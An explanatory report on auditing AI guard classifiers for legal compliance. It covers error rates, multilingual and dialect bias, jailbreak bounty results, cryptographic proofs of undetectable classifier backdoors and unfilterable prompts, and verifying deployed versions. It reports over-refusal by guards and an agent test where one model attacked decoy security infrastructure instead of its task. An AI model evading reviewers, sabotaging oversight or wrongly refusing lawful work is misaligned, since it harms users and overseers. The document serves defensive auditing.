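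A precision of 15 percent may be acceptable if a compliance team reviews what the guard flags. The team can read 590 exchanges a month and will find 90 violations among them, without having to search all million exchanges. If the guard automatically blocks whatever it flags, however, it blocks about 500 lawful requests a month. In both cases, the guard also misses 10 violations, which nobody sees.

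### How many cases a test needs

A guard that makes no mistakes on 1,000 permitted cases doesn't necessarily have a false positive rate of zero. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants n to be large enough that a clean result would have at most a 5 percent chance if the error rate were p or higher. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

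n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small rates this is close to 3/p.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate below 0.05% | 5,990 permitted cases | About 9,500 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 real violations | 473 |
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 real violations | 46 |

A guard can meet the limit and still be likely to fail this test. One with a true false positive rate of 0.04 percent has only about a 9 percent chance of getting through 5,990 cases without an error. A vendor whose guard fails may be tempted to try again with a new sample. But a guard exactly at the limit passes one test in 20, so ten attempts give it about a 40 percent chance of at least one clean result. The auditor should ask how many tests the vendor ran, including those it didn't report.

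Published samples are often too small for the rates people want to quote. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service to estimate that their first constitutional classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. Even if they had found no additional refusals, a sample of that size could only have shown that the rate was below 0.06 percent.

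The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and sampled at random from the traffic the guard will face. A thousand cases that a language model wrote from ten templates may provide little more evidence than ten independent cases.

### Finding violations and labelling them

Permitted cases are easy to find, but if one exchange in 10,000 breaks the rule, someone has to read about three million random exchanges to find 299 real violations. Reading only the flagged exchanges is much quicker, but it measures precision and not recall, because the violations the classifier missed are all among the unflagged exchanges. In the example above, the 999,410 unflagged exchanges contain 10 violations.

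Testers usually write violations themselves or have a language model write them. A guard that catches all 299 invented violations in a test probably misses fewer than 1 percent of violations *of that kind*. Real violations may be less obvious, particularly if the people involved don't realise they are breaking a rule.

Someone also has to decide which cases are violations. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, built a test from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI, covering 13 language settings. They gave five language models the relevant rule, had each model label every case, and kept only the cases on which at least four models agreed. People who labeled a sample of the remaining cases agreed with the models' labels 81.6 percent of the time on average.

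Discarding disputed cases makes the labels more reliable, but those cases are the most likely to end up in court, so an error rate measured on the rest will probably be too low.

Mistaken labels cause a further problem when the claimed error rate is very low. If 1 percent of the labels in a sample of 5,990 are wrong, the sample contains about 60 wrong labels, and the test allows no errors. A lawyer can recheck every case where the guard and the label differ, provided there are few of them. This won't reveal cases where both are wrong, which may be common if similar models produced the labels and the guard's training data.

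### What published tests have found

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 on examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. For unsafe content, its precision was 0.59 and its recall 0.54. It also wrongly flagged 11 percent of the safe examples. These figures imply that about 23 percent of the test set was unsafe. In the agent's traffic, with 100 violations in a million exchanges, a classifier with the same error rates would catch 54 violations and wrongly flag about 110,000 safe exchanges.

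ToxicChat is closer to what Meta built the guard for than the regulatory cases in OmniCompliance are. On those cases, Sadhu and colleagues found that guards at their default thresholds caught only 8 to 22 percent of violations. They attribute this mostly to the thresholds, because the guards ranked the cases fairly well but gave nearly all of them low scores.

To check this, they reset each guard's threshold using ten labelled pairs of cases from the new domain. They measured the effect by F1, which combines precision and recall:

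F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Qwen3Guard's F1 rose from 0.16 to 0.80 and WildGuard's from 0.12 to 0.72, but the smallest Llama Guard 3 model's rose only from 0.27 to 0.58. If half the cases are violations, a guard that flags everything scores 0.67, so the repair worked well for Qwen3Guard and hardly at all for Llama Guard. Even an F1 of 0.80 may not be good enough, because on a balanced set it could mean a recall of 80 percent with a false positive rate of 20 percent, or about 200,000 wrongful flags per million exchanges that contain no violation.

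A threshold that works in one domain may not work in another. When Sadhu and colleagues used a single threshold for their own probe across domains, its false positive rate at 95 percent recall rose to between 77 and 94 percent. An auditor should ask which cases the company used to set the threshold and measure the error rates on different cases.

Guard classifiers can also make the opposite error and flag harmless requests that sound dangerous. WildGuard flagged 75 percent of the prompts in OR-Bench, a test of such requests. A compliance department's false positive rate may be closer to this figure than to WildGuard's rate on ordinary traffic, where few requests sound alarming.

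BabelSafe gives more recent figures for rules taken from official texts. The purpose is fairly clear in its direct requests, and its reworded requests express the same purpose in professional or bureaucratic language. The last column covers replies that break a rule without sounding malicious.

| Guard | Direct requests: recall | Direct requests: false positives | Reworded requests: recall | Reworded requests: false positives | Replies: recall |
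|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 30% | 4% | 16% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% | 44% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% | 6% | 97% | 19% | 49% |

gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard received the relevant rule with each case, and the other three did not. This is a fair picture of how companies use these guards, but it doesn't show which model is better at the same task. Zhao's team also trained BabelGuard on cases from the process that produced the test, which surely helped it.

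The results for gpt-oss-safeguard show how much a false positive rate depends on the permitted cases in the test. It wrongly flagged 27 percent of the permitted direct requests but almost none of the reworded ones. A language model had created the permitted direct requests by slightly editing violations to reverse their intent, so they were unusually easy to confuse with real violations. Neither figure predicts the false positive rate on an insurer's email. The recall for replies is more worrying, because an auditor mainly cares about the agent's own conduct, and every guard in the table missed at least half of the violations in replies.

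### The same guard in other languages

Most developers train and test guards mainly in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, took 1,220 labelled actions by AI agents and translated only the user's request, leaving the actions, data and correct verdicts unchanged. They tested 19 guards on the original and translated versions. They also tested a version with slightly different spacing to estimate how many verdicts would change without translation.

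When the request was in Amharic, the recall of a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell by 7.4 percentage points. A 30-billion-parameter model from the same family instead wrongly blocked 5 percentage points more of the permitted actions. Some individual changes were much larger than the averages. Translating one instruction into Turkish raised the share of actions that a specialised guard blocked from 12 to 92 percent. The strongest models' results hardly changed. One of these models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts even when the researchers withheld the request. It evidently didn't need the request to judge these actions, but that isn't entirely reassuring, because whether an action is lawful often depends on what the user authorised.

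*HaloGuard 2.0*, a November 2026 report on an open guard, gives the guard's multilingual version an average F1 of 83.1 percent over 17 languages, compared with 87.1 percent in English. An auditor for a company with customers in Thailand would need the Thai figure, and separate error rates as well, since F1 doesn't show whether the guard's errors are mostly missed violations or mostly flagged permitted cases.

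Measuring each language separately requires many more cases. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, calculated that with ten languages, 100 cases in each and a true error rate of 10 percent everywhere, the highest and lowest measured error rates would still differ by about 9 percentage points by chance. A tester needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one language has an error rate 10 points higher than the others, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. Each language needs that many violations and, separately, that many permitted cases.

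### A refusal rate is a different measure

The figure of 0.05 percent in the example also appears in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but there it has another meaning. In the month's trial on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that their system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. This is a refusal rate, which includes correct refusals as well as wrongful ones:

refusal rate = r × v + f × (1 − v)

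In the example, the guard flags 590 of a million exchanges, so its refusal rate is 0.059 percent. That is close to its false positive rate of 0.05 percent because violations are rare. For the same reason, a refusal rate of 0.05 percent puts a rough ceiling on the false positive rate for that traffic as a whole. It gives no information about recall, however, because a guard that never flags anything has a refusal rate of zero but catches no violations.

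The rate also depends heavily on who uses the system. Most people's conversations with Claude have nothing to do with chemical weapons, so they hardly test a classifier for them. Chemists may face a much higher rate. Cunningham and colleagues mention that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but the overall figure doesn't show how often this happens. A retention guard would likewise have a very low refusal rate if most of the records it processed were a week old.

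Even refusal rates for similar systems are hard to compare. Sharma and colleagues reported 0.38 percent for the first generation, while Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073 percent for their own version of that design. Different thresholds and traffic may explain much of the difference. An auditor who receives a refusal rate should ask for a sample of the refusals and have someone check how many were justified.

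### Equally accurate guards can apply different rules

Suppose two guards each miss 20 of 200 records that a company has kept beyond 90 days. The first has in effect learned a limit of 100 days and misses every record between 91 and 100 days old. The second has learned the right limit but misses records in which the personal data appears only in free-text notes. Both have a recall of 90 percent and may have the same false positive rate, so an auditor who knows only these rates can't tell that the guards apply different rules.

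Something similar happened when *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) used two real guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, to classify whether 200 responses complied with harmful requests. Each guard labeled 65 responses as complying, but their labels differed on 14, seven in each direction. The labels matched on the other 93 percent, so the difference was modest on these fairly clear cases.

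*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that models that perform about equally well can disagree about the same text because of chance in training. The researchers fine-tuned the same small language model 40 times to detect toxic text, changing only the random seed, which determines, among other things, the order in which the model receives its training examples. They kept the 35 models that performed about as well as a reference model. For 34 percent of the texts, at least two of the 35 disagreed, and an average pair disagreed on 8.3 percent. Some disagreements were over texts that every human annotator had labeled the same way.

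Gomez and colleagues compare this with a judge who flips a coin, and argue that it violates the principle that restrictions on speech must follow from rules. The comparison is a little too strong, because only about 14 percent of the models dissented on a typical disputed text, far from an even split. The 34 percent would also rise if they trained more models, because each new one might disagree on texts where the others agreed. The models also weren't very accurate, which left plenty of room for disagreement. The reference model was 83 percent accurate on one test set but only 58 to 68 percent on three others.

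More accurate guards should disagree less often, because two guards can reach different verdicts only when at least one of them is wrong. If each is wrong in 1 percent of cases, they differ in at most 2 percent. The legal problem remains for the people in those cases, because a company could have installed the other guard with equal justification and reached the opposite verdict.

Research since then suggests that disagreement is still common on harder material. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that pairs of language models judging the same items agreed on 63 to 88 percent of them. Rewording the policy changed some of each model's verdicts, but mostly on different items for each model. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models applying the same written policy usually agreed on the verdict. When they disagreed, they also tended to cite different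 parts of the policy, so at least some of the disagreements seemed to be about how to interpret it.

High agreement can also be misleading when violations are rare. *MUSE* (2026) reports that WildGuard and a language model agreed on 98.3 percent of 1,175 single exchanges. Nearly all of these were harmless, however, and two guards that rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

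κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.65, which implies that about 95 percent agreement would be expected by chance. On longer conversations, agreement fell to 62.1 percent and κ to 0.28. Agents usually work through many steps, so the lower figures are probably more relevant to them.

A model sometimes gives different verdicts on the same question. *Jagged Judges* (2026) asked each question ten times with the models' deliberate randomness switched off. Verdicts still changed in 1.1 percent of cases for Claude 4.6 Opus and 11.7 percent for a reasoning version of Grok 4.1. They changed more often on items that human annotators had also disagreed about.

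An auditor can use such disagreements to find cases that need closer attention. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats models as competitors if their error rates differ from a reference model's by no more than a chosen tolerance. A vendor could train five versions of its guard with different seeds, check that they are about equally accurate, and send any case they disagree on to a person. This would cost more and wouldn't catch mistakes that all five share. But it would identify some verdicts that depend on chance, which nobody can do by examining one trained guard.

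### Proxies for protected groups

A guard can also reach a low error rate by relying on features that correlate with violations in its training data but have nothing to do with the law. If those features also correlate with ethnicity, religion or disability, most of the errors may affect one group.

Sabadin and colleagues review earlier research in which classifiers labelled African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other English. The labels in the data were part of the cause, since annotators called fewer of the texts offensive when researchers told them which dialect the writer was probably using. Classifiers can also label text as offensive more often when it contains words that merely name a group, if those words appear mostly in abusive training examples.

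The problem persists in newer systems. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators and found that one blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than in Standard American English. A comparison with a similar amount of mistyping suggested that the filter was reacting to the dialect and not just to unfamiliar spelling. Indian English, however, made almost no difference. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a related shortcut, in which a non-Latin script alone can raise a guard's score, and training data designed to remove it.

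None of these filters enforces a legal rule, but a guard for insurance fraud could easily learn something similar if investigators had looked mostly at claims from certain neighbourhoods. Removing names and ethnicity from the input wouldn't solve this, because postcodes and wording carry some of the same information. In the EU and Britain, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage can be unlawful unless the company can justify it, so using the guard to enforce fraud law might break discrimination law.

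An overall rate can conceal this completely. Suppose a group accounts for 2 percent of permitted exchanges and the guard wrongly flags 1 percent of them, compared with 0.03 percent for everyone else. The overall false positive rate is

0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.03% ≈ 0.05%

so the group's rate is more than 30 times as high, but the total still looks excellent. A random sample of 5,990 permitted cases would include only about 120 from this group. Even if the guard made no errors on those, the result would support only a rate below about 2.5 percent. The auditor needs a separate, much larger sample from the group, and a company may not know which of its customers belong to it. Paired tests avoid that difficulty. A tester can rewrite the same request in another dialect, or change the name and neighbourhood on a claim, and check whether the verdict changes.

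### One case among a million

All these rates describe large groups of cases, but a legal duty usually applies to each individual case. Under the GDPR, a company can't justify keeping one customer's data for 400 days by showing that it deleted 999 other records on time. Gomez and colleagues similarly argue that a person is wronged when a model removes their lawful post, even if the same model prevented a mistake elsewhere.

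A low error rate doesn't make a guard legible. A guard with 90 percent recall catches nine in ten violations on average, but an outsider can't predict from that figure whether it will catch a particular one. With a coded rule, the outsider could work that out by reading its text.

Measuring narrower groups makes individual verdicts easier to predict. If a guard caught all 299 test violations that were between 91 and 100 days old, its verdict on the next such record is fairly predictable. But every group needs its own sample, so ten groups would require 2,990 violations, and a policy with several exceptions has far more than ten relevant combinations of conditions.

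Some legal duties concern the system as a whole. The GDPR, for example, requires security measures appropriate to the risk, and a well-measured error rate is good evidence of whether a company has met that duty. It is much weaker evidence that the company complied with a rule in any particular case.

Defenders of learned guards often point out that human enforcement makes mistakes too. A comparison by Sabadin and colleagues helps test how strong this defence is. They compared five automated systems in 11 languages with individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases, on the task of telling implicit hate speech from harmless text that resembled it. They scored the people by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of permitted cases correctly allowed, and the systems mainly by AUROC, which slightly favours the systems.

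The systems did reliably worse than the human annotators in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. In English the best guard scored 0.87 and the annotators 0.99, and in Arabic the scores were 0.59 and 0.86. In French, annotators scored only 0.70 because they wrongly labelled 55 percent of the harmless cases as hateful, and all three guard models did about as well or better. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the guards, because their developers built them to judge requests to chatbots under broader safety policies. The English test also favored the annotators by keeping only cases on which most of them agreed with the official label.

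It is also fair to compare guards and human reviewers by how many violations each finds in total, not only by accuracy on the same case, because no company will pay people to read a million exchanges. A team that checks a random 1 percent would find about one of the 100 violations, while the guard finds 90. If the realistic alternative is hardly any enforcement, even a mediocre guard may protect more people, provided that someone reviews its flags before they cause harm.

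Human and automated errors also differ in kind. Ten clerks will make different mistakes, and some will ask a colleague when they are unsure. A guard that has learned a limit of 100 days instead of 90 makes the same mistake with every record between 91 and 100 days old, in every office that uses it. This consistency makes the error easier to find and correct, but anyone who discovers it first can exploit it repeatedly.

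## Testing against deliberate evasion

Suppose an employee notices that a guard has learned a limit of 100 days instead of 90, and starts deleting every record on day 99. The guard's recall may have been nearly 100 percent until then, but it falls to zero even though the guard hasn't changed. Error rates depend on the cases as well as the guard, and here the employee has chosen cases that the guard misses.

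The sample-size formula fails for the same reason, because it assumes random cases. Someone who wants to evade the guard keeps rewording a request until it passes. Suppose only one rewording in 10,000 gets through. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which reaches 95 percent after about 30,000 attempts, and a program can make those automatically. The arithmetic is the same as the tester's, but it now favours the attacker. Real attackers may need fewer attempts because they learn from each refusal, and they can reuse or share whatever works.

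Testing a larger random sample hardly helps against deliberate evasion. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but this will miss strange behaviour on rare inputs.

Tests on AI models show that results from fixed test cases can be misleading. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with attackers who adapted over a conversation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed about 18 percent of the time on single prompts and 73 percent against adaptive attackers. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate in conversations,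 about 8 percent. Cisco tested models, not separate guards, but a buyer who compares guards only on fixed prompts could also misjudge which one best resists adaptive attackers.

The agent itself may also try to get past the guard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which an automatic reviewer refused an agent's action. The agent failed if it then retried a similar command or exploited a weak configuration to avoid the review. OpenAI's Astra model never tried to get around the reviewer. In another test, with production safeguards off, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol targeted decoy security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

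### Loopholes and bypasses

If the nightly deletion program calculates a record's age from the date of its last change, an employee can keep a record forever by making a trivial edit every few weeks. This is a loophole because the code works as written but allows something the law forbids. An auditor can find it by reading the code, and a programmer can close it by using the date of collection instead.

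Readers of written rules do overlook loopholes. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a platform that runs contracts written as program code. The attacker stole over $60 million by using a flaw that had seemed only a theoretical edge case. Reading the code hadn't prevented the theft, but people could use it afterwards to establish exactly why the contract had paid out.

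A classifier bypass occurs when the network allows a request that the policy plainly forbids. Rereading the policy won't reveal the flaw, because the policy is correct. Nobody can find it by reading the network's weights either, so testers have to try inputs. In a footnote, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to discover and patch than jailbreaks.

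Bypasses make a guard less legible as well as less secure, because an outsider who reads the policy will wrongly predict that the guard blocks the request. Ordinary misses have the same effect, but an attacker who knows a bypass can produce such cases at will. That attacker can predict the guard's verdict better than an auditor who has studied the policy.

People can fool coded rules too, for example by entering a false date, but an auditor can see from the rule's text that the verdict depends on the date and so knows what to check. If the policy still predicts the guard's verdicts for people who aren't trying to evade it, that may be good enough for a guard that catches careless mistakes. It is less reassuring for a fraud rule, since the people it targets have a reason to look for a way around it.

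### The attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic paid people to attack its constitutional classifiers and published unusually detailed results. Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions, offering rewards of up to $35,000. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many requests.

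Language models graded each reply against a list of important details. A reply counted as a success for the attacker if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. The team classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded on more than five questions | Attacks that succeeded on all eight |
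|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. Cunningham and colleagues claim that no attack drew answers to all eight questions "comparable in detail to an undefended model". This is a good result, but one attack, which took 30 hours to discover, succeeded on six or seven of the questions. At the start of the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, and this attack seems to qualify. When they report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, they mean one that works on all eight.

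A reply with 45 percent of the unguarded model's score also doesn't count as "comparable", so it is recorded as a successful defence. The table omits attacks that work on five questions or fewer. These choices make sense for weapons, since building one takes many steps and an attacker needs detailed help with most of them. They suit legal duties less well, because an agent that reveals one patient's diagnosis has already broken the law.

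The improvement between versions is also less certain than it looks from the rates. High-risk attacks fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but the second rate is based on a single attack. If the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break per attempt, the newest would still have at most one of the two systems' 14 high-risk attacks about 15 percent of the time by chance. The same calculation for the newest system and its immediate predecessor gives about 50 percent. The team had also replaced four of the questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

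The predecessor's test results are the best reason for caution. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty result was accurate but depended on who had searched and how. Although the final system may well be harder to break, an auditor should still ask who attacked it, with what tools and access, for how long, and what they counted as success.

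### Results since then

A classifier can block most jailbreaks and still have a serious bypass. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first-generation system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but participants in a bounty programme still found one universal jailbreak.

Government testers have had similar results with other systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested. It also compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for some kinds of request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

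The institute later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

For the next model, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The institute still found universal jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards in every round of testing up to launch, according to a summary of the card by the security company Penligent. Some took only hours to find, though the testers knew more about how the system works than ordinary users do.

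Another test of GPT-5.6 Sol, three weeks after its release, had a different outcome. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models, all using publicly documented methods. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

| Model | Approximate cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
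|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; above $14,200 |

The two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible because FAR.AI combined known methods, while the institute's specialists had better access and tested the safeguards before release. FAR.AI warns that withstanding its attacks doesn't make a model secure. A finding of "none" is therefore most useful as a lower bound on the cost to one kind of attacker.

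None of this testing concerned data retention or consumer law, where safeguards may be much weaker. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team said that one model's safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, while those in other harmful categories took about ten minutes. He attributed the difference to the companies' investment in preventing a few kinds of misuse. Anthropic lists fraud and scams among the topics outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, although separate classifiers cover some of these topics. A company therefore can't assume that a guard that is hard to evade on weapons questions will be as hard to evade on questions about refunds.

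An auditor needs a separate definition of a serious bypass for each legal rule, agreed before testing begins. New scales for rating jailbreaks won't supply these definitions. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a November 2026 draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The draft gives most weight to how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. By that standard, tricking a guard into ignoring a 400-day-old record would score zero, since anyone can keep a record too long without AI.

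### Two results from cryptography

Testing can't show whether a good enough guard could stop every attack. Ball and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, there are models for which no efficient external prompt filter can do so.

The theorem concerns a powerful, untrusted model and a filter that checks each prompt before the model receives it. Developers may train the filter by querying the model, but in use the filter lacks full access to the model's internals and runs much faster than the model. It must also let nearly all innocent prompts through. The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

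The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In the classic version, the solver has to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

Solving the puzzle means starting with a number r, squaring it t times in a row, and taking the remainder after division by n, the product of two large secret primes. As far as anyone knows, someone without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so adding more computers doesn't help. The puzzle's creator can use the primes to replace the enormous exponent, 2^t, with a much smaller one. Ball and colleagues choose t so that the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't. The filter can't distinguish a harmful instruction locked in this way from the random variation among innocent prompts.

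The theorem therefore assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but cryptographers have candidates that rely on factoring large numbers being hard, or on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard. Two other theorems cover more powerful filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a shared secret or a public key. A fourth covers filters on the model's outputs when it is hard to judge whether an output is harmful.

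Goldwasser and colleagues studied a flaw in the classifier itself. They showed that a dishonest company could train a classifier so that anyone with a secret key can change an input slightly and get the verdict they want. They gave two kinds of construction:

- The first can add a flaw to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce. Without the key, an auditor who can only submit inputs has no feasible way to find even one on which the altered classifier differs from the original. An auditor with the weights might still notice the flaw.
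- The second hides the flaw even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proofs cover two simple kinds of classifier, not fine-tuned language models. They assume that a certain lattice problem is hard, or that it is hard to find a hidden cluster of connected points in a large random network.

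*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if an attacker can plant a flaw only through the labels of training examples, an auditor with equally many labelled examples can rerun the training and recover the hidden rule. The auditor may struggle to obtain examples that trigger the flaw. Still, a contractor who only labels data poses less of a threat than a vendor who controls the whole training process.

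The autumn 2026 mathematical results don't appear to overturn these theorems. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding a faster method for a logic problem called 3-SAT. The new method is still slower than polynomial time, and the cryptographic assumptions mostly require only that no polynomial-time attack exists. The best known methods for factoring were already faster than exponential. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of primes and doesn't provide a fast way to factor n. A proof that P equals NP would undermine the assumptions, but that question remains open.

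A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on December 5, 2026 is more relevant because it reports weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. It doesn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they include any of the schemes above. The companies say the newer US post-quantum standards, which rely largely on lattice problems, are unaffected. The theorems also don't depend on a particular product, since any secure signature scheme would work for the first hidden flaw.

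Neither theorem shows that a particular guard is defective. Ball and colleagues proved that some models can't be protected by an external filter, but every model now on sale could still be protectable. They acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, since it has to look for puzzles in its prompts and solve them. Their result also doesn't directly apply to a probe, which reads the model's activations. Similarly, showing that a vendor could plant a hidden flaw is no evidence that one has done so.

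Because of these theorems, a vendor can't truthfully promise that its filter will make every model safe, and an auditor shouldn't conclude from testing a classifier and inspecting its weights that it contains no hidden flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead, for instance by supplying the random numbers it uses and requiring proof that the trainer followed the agreed method. This works better when the vendor only provides computing power than when it also designs the method.

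### The defenders' reply

Developers mostly accept that someone will evade their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any provider today and that universal jailbreaks will likely appear eventually. The company aims to make bypasses narrow or resource-intensive, and to detect and stop the successful ones quickly.

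Cost can deter attackers. Hardly anyone would spend $14,200 to keep one customer's address, though a fraudster might spend it to steal more. A bypass can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on the older classifiers. One reduced the guarded model's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74 percent to 49 percent, and the other reduced it to 32 percent.

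Several layers of defence should help too. If three guards each missed 10 percent of attacks independently, only 0.1 percent would pass all three. The true figure is probably higher, because attackers look for inputs that fool all the guards, and guards trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses. A coded rule is a particularly useful extra layer for legal duties. For example, a program that allows refunds only to the original card won't send the money elsewhere, however cleverly someone words the request.

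Anthropic also uses a safety margin by having its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. Some bypasses then get only those requests through, not the dangerous ones. A retention guard could similarly flag records after 80 days, so that someone who fools it by a few days still meets the 90-day limit. However, a safety margin also blocks more people's lawful requests.

Monitoring can catch what the guards miss, but it requires keeping records. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days for this purpose, so a company that uses similar monitoring to enforce data protection law has to make sure the monitoring itself complies with that law. If monitoring finds a record kept past its deletion deadline, the company can still delete it, but the company can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis.

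Developers can fix a bypass quickly, as the Fable 5 case shows. On June 12, 2026, the US government restricted access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a bypass. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because less capable models could do the same things. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

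The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who closes the loophole in the deletion program can tell from the code which other records the change affects, but a company that retrains a classifier has to test it to find out which other requests are affected. The error rates an auditor measured before the retraining may no longer be correct.

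## Checking that the tested classifier is the one in use

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and changed its safeguards at least three times in the next two months, so error rates measured at launch soon went out of date. Even if a company changes nothing, the classifier an auditor tests may differ from the one that handles customers' requests. The vendor may have supplied a test copy with different settings, or some requests may never reach the classifier.

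### What has to match

An auditor with access to the files can first check that the weights match by comparing the files' hashes. A hash is a short number that a standard function computes from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so if the tested and installed files have the same hash, they are for all practical purposes identical.

Identical weights can still give different verdicts, so the auditor also has to check the threshold, the policy version and the routing. If the tests used a threshold of 0.5 and the operator later raised it to 0.8, the guard probably misses more violations than the test results suggest. For a guard that reads the policy, the policy version is the text in the prompt. For a trained guard, it is the version the developers used to make the training examples. The routing determines which requests go to which guard and what happens after a flag.

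Finally, the auditor needs to know how much of the traffic the guard covers. A guard can't catch violations it never receives, so

effective recall = recall × share of violations that reach the guard

The company in the earlier example has 100 violations in a million exchanges and a guard with 90 percent recall. If a tenth of the traffic bypasses the guard and violations are spread evenly, the guard catches 81 of them instead of 90. If half the violations are in that tenth, it catches only 45. A company can easily count the share of traffic that passes through the guard, but the share of violations that does so matters more and is much harder to determine.

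Coverage can be low even at a company that takes monitoring seriously. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's figures for the AI monitors that check its staff's use of its models after the fact. One monitor covers a quarter of the exchanges in common coding tools where an agent might take an impactful action, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. If an agent did something wrong 1,000 times in that other traffic, a 0.2 percent sample would have about an 86 percent chance of including at least one instance, but it would have only a 0.2 percent chance of including a single unlawful deletion.

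People outside the company can check very little of this:

| What must match | An outsider | A customer | An auditor with access |
|---|---|---|---|
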